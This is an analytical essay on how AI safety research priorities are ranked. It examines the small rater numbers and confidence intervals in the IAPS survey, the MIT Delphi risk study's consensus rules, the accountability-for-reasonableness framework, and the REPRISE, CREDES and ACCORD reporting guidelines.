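Saeri and colleagues used several measures in one Delphi study, and their results show how much a ranking depends on the question asked. Only three of the top five risks by severity (dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralisation) were also among the five that panel members most often named as one of their three greatest concerns. The other two most often named were deliberate disinformation and the loss of a shared sense of reality.

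The range of risks also changed between the two questions. Experts rated severity only for risks in their own field, but everyone could choose from all 24 when naming their concerns. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may have picked well-publicised risks from outside their expertise, or considered factors that the severity scale didn't cover. They could separate the two explanations by counting only the choices each expert made among the risks they had rated.

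The wording of a scale can also affect the result. After a pilot, Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some AI harms may already cost more than $10 billion a year. The lower threshold would have counted more outcomes as catastrophic and presumably raised the estimates. The researchers warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across the 10 per cent line in their headline result. The scale also described only harms to people and institutions, so experts struggled to rate harm to AI systems. That risk received low ratings, but the researchers caution against reading them as a judgement that it is unimportant.

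The rule for combining scores has usually mattered less than the choice of questions and panel, so organisers have more reason to worry about those. Stakeholder weights barely changed CHNRI rankings, and averaging would barely have changed the IAPS ranking. The RAND and Irregular top five did change completely under a different formula, but that formula added information about effort and existing work.

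### One mark in the IAPS ranking

The newborn health standard refers to the number of people who score each idea. The IAPS survey had 53 respondents, which would be enough if they had all rated every area, but each area had about five raters. Eight of the 15 areas on the published list of the most promising had four or fewer ratings for importance.

The top-ranked area, emergence and task-specific scaling patterns (forecasting new abilities), had three importance ratings, all of them 5. Four people rated its tractability, with an average of 4.25. The promise score, which is mean importance multiplied by mean tractability, was:

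5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25

If one of the three had marked importance as 3 ("neutral") instead, the mean would be (5 + 5 + 3) ÷ 3 = 4.33, and the score would be:

4.33 × 4.25 = 18.42

This moves the area from first to sixth, behind the areas originally ranked second to sixth, whose scores range from 20.22 to 18.59. A mark of 4 would have put it third. Adding a fourth rater who gave it 4 would also have moved it out of first place, even with the original marks unchanged.

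The area would also have been left out of the ranking if one person had skipped the importance question, because O'Brien and colleagues required at least three ratings. Rudan and colleagues claim that no single participant can decide the final ranks in the CHNRI method, because each contributes only a small fraction of the score. That is broadly true with about 48 scorers, the average in CHNRI exercises, but with three raters, each controls a third of the average score.

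A confidence interval shows how far an average might be from the one that a much larger group of similar experts would give. The usual formula is:

interval = mean ± t × s ÷ √n

Here n is the number of ratings and s is their standard deviation, which measures how spread out they are. The multiplier t is larger for small samples because a few ratings give a poor estimate of the spread. For a 95 per cent interval, t is 4.30 with three ratings, 3.18 with four and 2.13 with 16.

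O'Brien and colleagues did not publish individual marks, but some can be worked out from the averages. An average of 4.67 from three raters must come from two 5s and a 4. Those marks have a standard deviation of 0.577, so the 95% margin of error is 4.30 × 0.577 ÷ √3 = 1.43. The table gives intervals for five areas, capped at 5, the highest possible mark.

| Research area | Raters | Mean importance | 95% interval |
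|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations | 3 | 4.67 | 3.23 to 5 |
| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4 | 4.75 | 3.95 to 5 |
| Oversight and monitoring of LLM agents | 9 | 4.67 | 4.12 to 5 |
| Detecting unmeasured or latent capabilities | 16 | 4.38 | 4.05 to 4.70 |
| Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 12 | 3.92 | 2.89 to 4.95 |

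The formula is only a rough guide for so few marks on a five-point scale, and it fails for the top-ranked area, which received three 5s. Their standard deviation is zero, so the interval would run from 5 to 5, as if the average were certain. Bootstrapping fails in the same way, because every resample would contain only 5s.

Three perfect marks for the importance of emergence are weak evidence that the area belongs in first place. Suppose only 37 per cent of all experts on emergence would rate its importance as 5. Three experts picked at random would still all choose 5 about one time in 20, since 0.37³ ≈ 0.05. If the other 63 per cent would choose 4, the true average is 4.37 and the area ranks sixth. If they would choose 3, the true average is 3.74, the promise score is 15.90, and the area ranks 21st.

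More raters help, but not enough to establish an exact order. Research on latent capabilities, meaning abilities a model has but does not show in tests, had 16 raters, the most of any area. If the errors in its two averages are independent, its promise score of 18.59 has an interval of about 16.9 to 20.3, which includes every score from second place to sixteenth.

Disagreement among raters also widens the interval. Twelve people rated the importance of building AI systems that engineers can formally verify as safe, yet that area's interval is wider than deception's, which had four raters. Some of the 12 evidently thought the work vital and others nearly worthless. The area's promise score, 13.06, is the same as that of access control, which most raters considered important but hard. A funder needs to know whether a score reflects disagreement, because a divided panel may be a reason to hear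 both sides before rejecting an area.

### What a larger panel cannot fix

The Delphi panel had 34 to 163 raters for each risk, but its intervals are still wide, as the estimates for its five most severe risks show.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
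| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

All five intervals overlap, so even this panel cannot reliably rank its leading risks. More raters would narrow the intervals but would not correct an error that most raters share.

Self-selection is one source of shared error. Only about 10 per cent of the people invited to the IAPS survey answered. Saeri and colleagues could track invitations for only some of their recruits. Of the 826 people they contacted directly or through colleagues' nominations, 163 (20 per cent) took part. The other 109 panel members seem to have come through a public self-nomination form or professional networks. Response was also low in a CHNRI health exercise, *Global research priorities to accelerate programming to improve early childhood development*, whose organisers asked 348 experts for research ideas and heard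 from 74 (21 per cent).

A low response rate distorts an average only if the people who reply differ from those who don't:

bias = (1 − response rate) × (average of those who answered − average of those who did not)

If the experts who did not answer the IAPS survey would have rated an area half a point lower than those who did, then at a response rate of 10 per cent the published average is 0.45 points too high. If O'Brien and colleagues had invited ten times as many people and again heard from 10 per cent, they would have had about 530 respondents and a much narrower interval, but the average would still be 0.45 points too high.

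Nobody knows how large this difference is in either AI exercise. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. They also cite forecasting research in which subject specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of accurate predictions. They describe their panel's estimates as consistent with those on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", so a risk their panel put at 10 per cent could have a forecast of 1 per cent. If the panel overestimated every risk by the same proportion, the order by probability would not change, but the finding that 18 of 24 risks have at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe might be wrong.

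Yoshida, Rudan and colleagues admit that they cannot predict how a low response rate affects their results. They suggest comparing people who answered at once with people who answered only after a reminder, since late responders may resemble those who never answer. O'Brien and colleagues sent three reminders in January 2025 and probably have the dates of the replies, so they could make this comparison, at least for areas with enough raters.

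People with similar backgrounds can also make the same errors. Rudan and colleagues list diversity and independence among the conditions for a crowd's opinion to be useful. Of the IAPS respondents who described themselves, 84 per cent named machine learning or computer science as their main field and 7 per cent named public policy or governance. In the Delphi study, 79 per cent of the panel came from Europe or North America. The split between richer and poorer countries in the newborn health exercise suggests that a different mix of countries could change the ranking of the risks, however many people took part.

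Even a perfectly stable ranking could be wrong. Stability shows that the organisers measured the panel's opinion well, not that the opinion is right. Researchers can compare a panel's factual knowledge with a known answer, but Rudan and colleagues note that it is hard to compare the accuracy of predictions before the outcome is known. Researchers can only find out whether the panel's opinion was right once someone has funded and finished the work.

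### What a funder can still rely on

O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat their results as directional. One way to see which directions hold is to stop small groups of raters from producing extreme averages. Statisticians do this by pulling each average towards the overall average, and by more when it rests on fewer ratings:

adjusted mean = (n × mean + 4 × overall mean) ÷ (n + 4)

This is the same as giving every area four imaginary raters who each give the average score. The choice of four is a judgement. Across the 76 ranked areas, the mean is about 3.82 for importance and 3.53 for tractability. For emergence, the adjusted importance is (3 × 5 + 4 × 3.82) ÷ 7 = 4.33, the adjusted tractability is 3.89, and the promise score falls to about 16.8.

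After this adjustment, oversight of LLM agents rises from fourth to first, and latent capabilities rise from sixth to second. Emergence drops from first to third, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations drop from second to eighth. But 13 of the 15 most promising areas stay in the top 15. Two areas on interactions between AI agents replace research on how LLMs reason and on controlling untrusted models. Oversight also comes first with two imaginary raters instead of four.

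A funder can therefore have some confidence that testing, monitoring and multi-agent research belong in the upper tier, but should ignore differences of a few places within that tier. Oversight and latent capabilities have the strongest case for ranking near the top, because they had nine and 16 raters respectively, who mostly agreed.

The low position of classical machine-learning theory is also fairly believable, though for a different reason. Three people rated each of the category's four scored areas, probably the same three each time. Respondents chose categories that matched their own expertise, so these raters had a motive to favour the subject, but they still gave the four areas average importance ratings between 2.00 and 2.67.

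A funder can conclude nothing about the 29 areas that received too few ratings to be scored. These include all the areas on fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy and systems other than LLMs, as well as tests of whether AI can automate AI research. They also include technical methods for limiting the concentration of power, a risk that the Delphi panel placed among its five most severe. Someone who reads only the ranked list could easily mistake an area's absence for a low score.

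Getting 50 ratings for each of 105 areas would take 5,250 assessments, nearly ten times the 546 that O'Brien and colleagues collected. A two-stage design would need fewer. Everyone on a panel of the same size would first rate the 20 broad categories, giving each about 50 ratings. The organisers would then ask for ratings of individual areas only within the leading categories. People would have to judge some categories outside their own field, but no category would drop out merely because few of its specialists had answered the survey.

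## Fair procedure: accountability for reasonableness

A stable ranking shows what a panel thinks, but people whose topics rank low may still ask why they should accept it. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin asked what makes an insurer's or public health service's refusal to pay for a treatment legitimate in the eyes of people who disagree with it. Their answer, accountability for reasonableness, is a set of four conditions for a fair procedure.

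### Why Daniels and Sabin turned to procedure

Some countries with universal health care first appointed national commissions to write principles for rationing. Daniels (2000), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, cites the argument that these principles proved too general and unclear to use in practice. Nearly everyone agrees that health services should treat the sick fairly, but people disagree about what that requires. *If You’re a Rawlsian, How Come You’re So Close to Utilitarianism* describes conflicts that Daniels considers typical, such as over how much priority to give the sickest patients when helping others would produce more health overall.

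Rid's *Justice and procedure* adapts one of Daniels's cases, in which a health provider is considering an expensive chemotherapy that adds about two months of life for roughly 60 per cent of patients who have no other options. Some people want to give these patients a last chance, while others want to spend the money on treatments that do more good. Neither side is confused or selfish, so more evidence about the drug may not settle the matter. AI safety funders face similar disagreements. Research on fabricated sexual images would help people who are being harmed now, while research on loss of control might prevent a much larger harm that may never happen.

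Daniels argues that people who cannot agree on principles may still agree on a fair way to decide. As they give reasons in case after case, they may also work out more detailed principles that they share.

### The four conditions

Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, an update on the framework, name the conditions as publicity, relevance, revisability and enforcement.

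**Publicity** means that decision-makers publish their decisions and the reasons for them. A hospital that stops supplying a drug should explain why to its patients, not only to the committee that made the choice. *Setting healthcare priorities in hospitals* (Barasa, Molyneux and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies of how hospitals allocate money and found that hospitals generally did not meet this condition. Managers often told only the people who had taken part in a decision, and left out the reasons.

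**Relevance** means that the reasons for a decision must be ones fair-minded people would accept as bearing on how to meet health needs fairly with limited resources. How common a disease is would count, but a department head's friendship with the director would not. One Ugandan hospital's formal criterion was need, which favoured the paediatric department because it received almost 40 per cent of emergencies. The surgical department still got higher priority because it had more prestige and its managers lobbied better.

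**Revision and appeals** means that people can challenge a decision, and decision-makers will change it if new evidence or arguments justify a change. Daniels discusses a study of committees that decided on new treatments for cancer and heart disease. After revision, their decisions took better account of differences between patients, but he thought the people affected should also have a way to appeal.

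**Enforcement** means that voluntary or public regulation makes sure decision-makers meet the other three conditions. For example, a health ministry could require insurers to publish their reasons and answer appeals within a month. Without enforcement, decision-makers could ignore these conditions whenever they were inconvenient.

Daniels and Sabin say that health systems in Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and Sweden explicitly apply the framework. It also influenced how the National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence, which advises the British health service on treatments, thinks about social values.

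### How research exercises measure up

*A review of selected research priority setting processes at national level* (Tomlinson, Chopra and colleagues, 2011) examined nine exercises in eight low- and middle-income countries. Malaysia and Brazil did best. Malaysia used a website to publish its timetable and how it chose participants, and was the only country to repeat its exercise. Brazil put its research topics out to public consultation. None of the nine exercises had a working appeals process, though Cameroon's organisers had listed one as an aim, and no country met the enforcement condition.

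Tomlinson and colleagues relied largely on presentations at a WHO meeting in 2008, and many countries had kept poor records, so some exercises may have been better than they look. Their coding is also debatable. They coded Pakistan's exercise as having no stakeholder involvement, although its national seminar included academics, businesses and non-governmental organisations. Three of the four authors had helped write up one of the exercises they assessed, a CHNRI exercise in South Africa, and they gave it some credit for transparency.

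Reviews of exercises on particular health topics found a similar pattern. *A systematic review to identify research priority setting* assessed 17 exercises on the health of Black and minority ethnic people. Sixteen stated their underlying values clearly and 14 described the participants, but only six described the procedure in detail. *Research priority setting in obesity* found that most organisers explained how they had set their priorities, but none reported a plan to update them, although one mentioned a future review. Organisers of research priority-setting exercises therefore tend to meet part of the publicity condition but not the revision and enforcement conditions.

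Hospitals do somewhat better on appeals. Four of the 12 hospital studies in Barasa and colleagues' review reported a formal appeals mechanism. In the other eight, dissatisfied staff went directly to the chief executive. Hospitals probably do better because their decisions have obvious losers, such as the head of a department whose budget shrinks, while the losers from a research list include future patients who will never know that a study of their disease ranked low. Most of the national exercises were also one-off, so there may have been nobody left to hear a complaint.

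### Objections and replies

One objection is that a fair procedure can produce a bad result. Rid responds by comparing three kinds of procedure. In roulette, any result is fair as long as nobody has rigged the wheel. When people share a cake, fairness means equal slices, which they can get by giving the cutter the smallest slice. A criminal trial also has a correct result, but even a well-run trial sometimes convicts an innocent person.

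Accountability for reasonableness fits none of these. Daniels believes that justice rules out some decisions, such as those that discriminate unjustifiably by race or sex, whatever the procedure, but that it leaves several acceptable options. Rid therefore describes the framework as a fair way of choosing among options that have already passed a test of justice.

Another reply distinguishes a legitimate decision from a right one. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* gives the example of an acquittal after a fair trial, which people can accept as legitimate even if they think the verdict is wrong. Legitimacy is a good reason to respect a decision, but it is not evidence that the decision was right. A fair priority-setting exercise can still overlook the research that would have prevented a disaster. *Ethical priority setting for universal health coverage* argues for combining a fair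 process with explicit criteria, including cost-effectiveness and priority for the worse-off.

The relevance condition is the hardest to apply. Rid shows that one of Daniels's definitions is circular, because it defines relevant reasons as those that fair-minded people accept, and fair-minded people as those who look for relevant reasons. In the chemotherapy case, both the last chance and the better use of money are relevant reasons, so the condition gives no way to choose between them. A provider could even pay for the drug from January to June and refuse to pay from July, giving an acceptable reason each time. Rid proposes adding a condition that each provider treat similar cases consistently.

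The condition still excludes reasons such as prestige and lobbying, but the framework does not specify who decides which reasons to exclude. *The ethical canary* adds that people disagree about procedures as well as principles, so shifting the debate to procedure does not end the disagreement.

Critics also object that the framework does not say who must take part. Health providers make the decisions, and the people affected can only appeal. Daniels thought that public involvement could improve the discussion but had no value in itself, because there was no democratic way to choose representatives. Rid replies that imperfect methods do exist, and that societies keep criminal courts even though courts make mistakes. Rid would require public involvement and bar decision-makers with major conflicts of interest. *Exploring the ethics of global health research priority-setting* applied the framework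 to research, and two of its three main questions were who should lead an exercise, and who should participate and how.

Rid also wants clearer rules for voting, since Daniels suggests only a majority or perhaps a "super-majority". Clearer rules matter more for research lists than for single treatments, because a majority vote can settle whether to pay for one drug but does not rank 105 research areas.

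People can also be present without having influence. Daniels noted that the only lay member of the heart committee was less effective than the three lay members of the cancer committee. Barasa and colleagues found that senior managers and persuasive speakers had more influence over hospital priorities than others. Later users of the framework have therefore added an empowerment condition, which requires organisers to reduce differences in power and help weaker participants contribute. James Lind Alliance workshops already do this, for example by hearing from everyone before open discussion begins.

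It is also unclear whether the framework achieves its purpose. Daniels and Sabin expect people to find decisions more acceptable if they can see the reasons. The reviews by Barasa and Tomlinson count which conditions organisers met, but this does not show whether meeting them made decisions more acceptable. *Does accountability for reasonableness work* is a plan to evaluate, with an audit tool, the decisions of groups that bought local health care in England. Evaluation of any kind is rare in research priority setting, according to *Evaluation of the Cochrane Consumers and Communication Group’s systematic review priority-setting project* (Synnot, Tong and colleagues, 2020).

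### Two AI safety exercises

Daniels and Sabin designed their conditions for bodies that can refuse people treatment. Nobody has to follow the IAPS ranking or the 2026 Singapore text, so it would be unfair to hold either to the standard of a national health service. But the organisers want governments and funders to use their results. If a public agency adopted one of the lists, researchers it turned down for funding would have good reason to ask how the organisers made the list.

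The two exercises have opposite weaknesses on publicity. Casper and Mindermann name the contributors to the Singapore text and explain how it developed. The writers drew on the International AI Safety Report and other recent priority lists, sent a draft to the steering committee and all the conference participants, and revised it over several rounds of written and in-person feedback. The result is meant to represent "points of broad consensus", but the account does not explain how the writers judged that a consensus was broad enough. There are no published votes or comments, so readers cannot tell how many people objected to a priority or which proposals the writers dropped.

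O'Brien and colleagues published the wording of the IAPS questions, descriptions of all 105 areas, the average scores, the number of raters and a list of the areas with too few ratings. Outsiders can use this to check the ranking and find its weak points, but not to learn why the raters gave the marks they did. The survey asked for written comments on obstacles and on how to measure progress, but not for the reasons behind each mark. The publicity condition requires reasons but not names, and raters can give reasons anonymously, as they can in a Delphi panel.

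On relevance, the Singapore text begins each policy field by stating what is at stake. For example, once a developer releases a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and the risks spread across borders. Most people would accept that as a reason for research on open models. The text also argues that doubts about safety are holding back the adoption of AI. People who want companies to adopt AI more slowly would not accept this as a reason to prefer one project to another. The text calls for stronger incentives for developers, but research on AI policy is outside its scope.

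O'Brien and colleagues gave reasons for their criteria, comparing their threshold for severe harm to the numerical safety goals that American nuclear regulators set for reactor accidents. The comparison is a reason to use a numerical threshold, but not a reason to count only deaths and economic damage. Someone who cares most about discrimination or sexual abuse could reasonably object that these numbers don't measure those harms. The survey also had no criterion for who suffers the harm, whereas the standard CHNRI criteria include equity.

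The Singapore exercise does better on revision. Its organisers repeated it, as Malaysia did with its own, and explained why they added societal resilience as a heading. But the account mentions feedback only from the steering committee and participants, so outsiders had no obvious way to object. The IAPS team plans to include more people in future surveys, but its report does not describe an appeals process for this one. A researcher whose field is missing could email the lead author, whose address is in the report, but would depend on one person's goodwill and leave no public record, much like hospital staff who complain to the chief executive.

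Neither exercise had anyone to enforce the conditions. The Singapore steering committee was the most obvious candidate for this role, but its members also commented on the text. In the IAPS exercise, the same people selected the areas, ran the survey, decided which areas had enough ratings and wrote the recommendations.

### What an appeal and an enforcement step could look like

Organisers of an AI safety list could publish a draft and accept appeals for a month. To prevent appeals based only on disappointment with the ranking, they could limit the grounds to four: a missing topic, a factual error, important new evidence, or a breach of the published procedure. The discovery that training a model to behave badly in one narrow area can make it misbehave more widely would have qualified as new evidence against the IAPS list. A privacy researcher could have pointed out that too few people rated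 privacy for it to get a score, and the organisers could have recruited more raters. Factual appeals would also suit the RAND and Irregular ranking, where overlooking one group can sharply change a project's cost-effectiveness score.

People who did not help make the list should decide appeals. If an appeal raises a question of judgement, they could send it back to the panel, which would rate the topic again after reading the appeal and a reply. They would then publish the appeal, the decision and the reasons. Moving one topic up a ranking moves others down, so researchers in the topics that would drop should have a chance to respond. Tomlinson and colleagues recommend resolving disputes without creating winners and losers, which is hard with a strict ranking and easier with broad tiers.

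Appeals can also favour powerful groups. An AI company can pay staff to write them, while a charity for fraud victims may never hear that the list exists. Rid similarly notes that people cannot appeal against health care decisions they do not know about, and recommends newsletters and public events. Organisers could write directly to groups that their panel did not include, and limit every appeal to two pages.

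Daniels argues that there must be "no secrets where justice is involved", but some reasons for a decision, like some issues in a horizon scan, are too dangerous to publish in full. Organisers could let an independent reviewer read the details they withhold and confirm publicly that the evidence supports the decision.

A funder is in the best position to enforce these rules. Before paying for an exercise, it could require a published protocol, a record of the comments and an appeals period. It could hold back the last payment until the organisers had answered every appeal, and refuse to base its grants on any list produced without these safeguards. For the Singapore exercise, the government agency that provides the secretariat could appoint an outside reviewer to compare participants' comments with the final text, and let contributors who disagree with a priority add a signed note.

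## Reporting guidelines: REPRISE, CREDES and ACCORD

People can only challenge a priority list if its organisers explain how they made it. Health researchers have checklists called reporting guidelines, which list what authors should include when they write up a particular kind of study. Three are relevant to priority setting. REPRISE covers priority-setting exercises in health research, CREDES covers Delphi studies, and ACCORD covers any formal method of reaching agreement in a group.

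A reporting guideline helps readers check how a study was done, but following one does not make the study sound. Suppose an organiser lets only one drug company's staff vote, and says so. The report would meet the REPRISE items on participants and conflicts of interest, but nobody should trust the ranking. *Reporting guideline for priority setting of health research (REPRISE)* (Tong, Synnot and colleagues, 2019) says that the checklist is not meant for judging the quality of an exercise and that it does not recommend any particular method. Conversely, a team may run a careful exercise but describe it so briefly that readers cannot tell it was careful.

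### How researchers developed the three guidelines

Tong and colleagues wrote REPRISE because published reports of priority-setting exercises left out a lot of information. In a review of 84 exercises on chronic disease in children, only 50 reported how the organisers had collected and ranked the topics. In a review of 36 exercises in Iran, 22 listed priorities without describing any method.

The team searched 21,556 records and found 13 reviews of past exercises and 13 frameworks for running or evaluating priority setting, but no framework for reporting it. They turned the advice in these sources into a draft checklist, then tested it on 30 published exercises chosen for their variety, with two people checking each one independently. The final version has 31 items in ten domains. Seven items concern context and scope, and six concern how organisers collect and edit the topics. Only two concern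 the ranking itself, one covering the method and criteria and the other the threshold for dropping a topic.

The investigators approved the final items without a vote by an outside panel. They built the checklist from existing frameworks, so it probably has some of the same gaps. It has no item on how many people rated each topic, how much the raters disagreed, or whether outsiders can obtain the data.

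CREDES is older and has a narrower scope. *Guidance on Conducting and REporting DElphi Studies (CREDES) in palliative care* (Jünger, Payne and colleagues, 2017) is based on a review of 30 Delphi studies that had produced guidance on the care of dying patients. Definitions of a "round" and a "modified" Delphi varied among the studies. The resulting 16 items mix advice on running a study with advice on reporting it. For example, researchers should define consensus before they start, test the material they show the panel for bias, and have an outside body review the final guidance.

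Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues (2024) developed ACCORD, a guideline for reporting consensus methods. They started with 56 possible items from a systematic review and their steering committee's suggestions, and recruited 72 people for a three-round Delphi study. The 35 items that remained follow the order of a journal article, from title to funding statement, and 21 of them concern methods.

| | REPRISE | CREDES | ACCORD |
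|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2019 | 2017 | 2024 |
| Type of study | Health research priority setting that involves stakeholders | Delphi studies, written for palliative care | All consensus methods in biomedicine |
| Basis | 26 frameworks and reviews, tested on 30 exercises | Review of 30 Delphi studies | Systematic review, then a Delphi panel of 72 |
| Items | 31 | 16 | 35 |
| Structure | Ten domains, from scope to conflicts of interest | Rationale, planning, conduct, reporting | Sections of a journal article |
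| Items the other two lack | Whether research has already answered the questions; plans to measure impact | Outside review of the result before publication | Naming the consensus method in the title; details of any advance registration |

A report on a research ranking produced by a Delphi panel would need to follow REPRISE for the choice of topics and ACCORD or CREDES for the voting. REPRISE does not cover evidence maps or value-of-information analysis unless stakeholders take part directly.

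### Whether the checklists improve reporting

The best evidence on whether reporting checklists improve reporting comes from CONSORT, the checklist for randomised trials. In a Cochrane review, Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) compared trials in journals that endorsed CONSORT with trials in journals that did not. Trials in the endorsing journals were reported more completely on most measures, but the difference was statistically clear on only a few. Journals that endorse a checklist may also have stricter editors, which could explain some of the difference.

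Researchers have measured gaps in reporting against REPRISE, but not the guideline's effect. *International research priority setting exercises in stroke* (Leitch, Logan and colleagues, 2022) used REPRISE to rate the reporting of 14 exercises and a separate checklist to rate their methods. None of the 14 did well on every item of either checklist. Reporting was good for 11 of 42 governance items (26 per cent), such as who led the exercise and how the organisers chose them, and for 8 of 28 implementation items (29 per cent). Several of the review's other percentages do not match its item counts. Two reviewers working separately agreed on 97 per cent of their REPRISE ratings, so the checklist seems clear enough for different readers to apply consistently.

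Ten of the 14 exercises appeared before 2016, so they could not have used REPRISE. Rudan expects REPRISE to lead to fuller reports. Testing this would require comparing exercises published before and after December 2019, ideally in some journals that require the checklist and some that do not.

Poor reporting can also keep an organisation's priorities out of later reviews. Leitch and colleagues had to leave one stroke organisation's priorities out of their combined summary of stroke research needs because the organisation had not described its methods.

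Authors can also complete the checklist after their exercise is over. An Australian team working on methamphetamine and newer drugs had finished its exercise before REPRISE came out. In *A clinical research priority setting study*, the team says that its report satisfies the guideline and attaches the completed form. The form is useful to readers, but the team assessed its own compliance. A team that completes the form late can still report how many people took part, but not why it dropped a topic if nobody recorded the reasons.

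### Two AI exercises against twelve items

The table compares the IAPS survey and the MIT Delphi study against ten REPRISE items and two items on consensus and participation that are central to CREDES and ACCORD. Neither study was health research, so neither team was obliged to follow these guidelines.

| Item | IAPS survey | MIT Delphi study |
|---|---|---|
| Target audience | Yes: funders, policymakers and researchers | Yes: policymakers, researchers and industry leaders |
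| Time frame and plans to update | Partly: two-year funding window; a continuously updated version is only an idea | Partly: risks to 2030; no date for a repeat |
| Who could take part | Partly: authors of key papers and other specialists, with no fixed minimum | Yes: minimum experience, checked by screening questions |
| Numbers and characteristics of participants | Partly: 53 people, of whom 43 described themselves | Partly: 272 people, with region recorded for 211 |
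| Payment or other reward | Not stated | Partly: many panel members are co-authors; payment not stated |
| How and why the list changed | Partly: about 15 specialists suggested changes; no list of rejected suggestions | Yes: existing taxonomy, with reasons for choosing it |
| Check for questions already answered | No | Not applicable to a list of risks |
| Threshold for leaving items out | Stated, but not followed | Yes: at least ten ratings, which every risk received |
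| Definition of consensus | None, though the report gives the spread of ratings for 15 areas | Yes, but in differing versions |
| Participation by round | Yes: one round, 53 of 515 invited | Yes: 214 of 272 completed all three |
| Plan to measure impact | No | No |
| Source of funding | No funder named in the acknowledgements | Yes: Commonwealth Bank of Australia |

The Delphi study does better, mainly because it has long supplementary files, including a page explaining its design decisions. Its data are also online, which REPRISE does not require. O'Brien and colleagues published the average rating and number of raters for every ranked area, but not the individual ratings.

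The table also shows the limits of a checklist. The IAPS survey gets full credit for reporting its response rate, although the low rate is its greatest weakness. It would have got the same credit without reporting how few people rated each area, because REPRISE has no item for that.

### The inconsistency in the IAPS top 15

Two of the 15 areas that O'Brien and colleagues list as most promising don't meet the requirement to average at least 4 for both importance and tractability. Research on safety in multi-agent interactions, in 11th place, averaged 3.86 for tractability, and research on how LLMs reason, in 12th, averaged 3.50.

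Two other areas meet the rule but are missing. Transparency and communication protocols ranked 16th, averaging 4.00 for importance and 4.25 for tractability. Pluralistic value alignment, which aims to make AI accommodate several value systems at once, ranked 19th, averaging 4.00 on both. In the full results, exactly 15 areas meet the stated rule, so the team probably counted them and then printed the first 15 rows of the ranking.

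Correcting the list would not change the first ten places, but the mistake could mislead someone deciding whether to fund research on how LLMs reason. The report's next table, which lists important areas where progress is harder, also includes that area. The report therefore presents it both as a good use of $10 million over two years and as a problem that probably needs more time and money.

The report also has smaller mismatches. Research on latent capabilities ranks sixth in the results table but seventh in the discussion, and evaluation methodology ranks 14th in the table but 12th in the discussion. The number of areas that are important but hard is eight in the executive summary and nine in the table. These look like remnants of earlier drafts, and none affects the scores. Readers can find them only because O'Brien and colleagues printed the full results.

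### The consensus rule in the MIT study

Saeri and colleagues give more than one version of their consensus rule for vulnerability and responsibility. In the methods section, consensus requires at least 90 per cent of ratings within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent exactly on it. The supplementary page on design decisions gives the second threshold as more than 50 per cent. Several figure captions mention only the 90 per cent condition, perhaps as shorthand.

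The version used can change whether the same ratings count as consensus. Suppose 100 experts rate how vulnerable a group is to a risk, and 5 give a rating of 2, 20 give 3, 55 give 4 and 20 give 5. The median is 4, and 95 per cent of the ratings are within one point of it. This is consensus under the 50 per cent rule but not under the 60 per cent rule. If only 40 experts had chosen 4, with 28 choosing 3 and 27 choosing 5, the ratings would meet only the 90 per cent condition.

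Saeri and colleagues report that experts reached consensus on 81 per cent of the ratings of actors' vulnerability with a median of 5 ("extremely vulnerable"), but on only 14 per cent of those with a median of 3 ("moderately vulnerable"). They conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. The 90 per cent condition makes consensus harder to reach at a median of 5, where only two answers (4 and 5) are within one point, than at a median of 3, where three are. The condition on exact agreement may have the opposite effect, because everyone who thinks the danger is extreme has to choose 5, however extreme they think it is. Anyone can use the open data to check which threshold produced the two percentages and how much they change under the other.

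The paper cites reviews of good practice as the basis for the rule, but does not say whether the team set it before seeing the ratings. Jünger and colleagues ask researchers to set the threshold beforehand, because those who choose it afterwards can pick one that gives them as much agreement as they want.

The MIT study's completion rate of 79 per cent is good for three rounds. In the Delphi study for ACCORD, 51 of the 72 recruits (71 per cent) completed the last round. But 58 experts left the MIT study, and the paper does not compare their early ratings with those of the people who stayed. If people with unusual views were more likely to leave, agreement would appear to rise each round even if nobody changed their mind.

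The survey form may have had a similar effect. In the second and third rounds, it was pre-filled with each expert's earlier answers. This saved time, since experts had many ratings to give for each risk, but anyone who clicked through quickly would have left their answers unchanged. Stable answers between rounds are therefore weak evidence that experts reconsidered and kept their views.

### Items that would need rewording for AI safety

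Most REPRISE items would work for AI safety as they are, including those on leadership, participants and funding. Others have medical examples that would need replacing. For example, the item on types of research question lists types such as causes, diagnosis, prevention and treatment. An AI version could list forecasting model capabilities, testing models for dangerous abilities, preventing harmful behaviour, protecting models from theft, and governance. Organisers who leave out a type should say so next to the ranking, where funders will see it.

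The REPRISE item on the form of the final priorities suggests naming a population, an intervention, a comparator and an outcome. An AI safety question could name a kind of model, a safeguard, an alternative and a measure of harm. For example, it could ask whether, for models that anyone can download, removing dangerous biology content from the training data prevents misuse better than training the model to refuse. The item on checking for existing answers mentions systematic reviews, but these are scarce in AI safety, so organisers should instead list the preprint servers, blogs and company reports they searched, and the date of the search.

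Dates matter more in AI safety than REPRISE assumes. Tong and colleagues cite suggestions to repeat an exercise every three to five years. The MIT panel gave its last ratings in November 2025, about seven months before the report's date of June 2026. An AI version of the time-frame item should require the dates of the ratings and the names of the most capable models available then, so readers can judge what the experts had in mind.

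The item on the number of participants should also require papers to report the number of raters for each topic and the spread of their scores. The item on conflicts of interest should cover people who rate their own field.

AI safety organisers would also need an item on their own use of AI. Saeri and colleagues disclose that LLMs helped to summarise experts' written comments, analyse the data and edit the paper. Between rounds, the panel saw the summaries above the original comments, so a misleading summary could have influenced the next ratings. The item could require organisers to name the model, describe what it did, say who checked its output and publish any summaries they showed the panel.

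## Whether ranked priorities change what gets funded and studied

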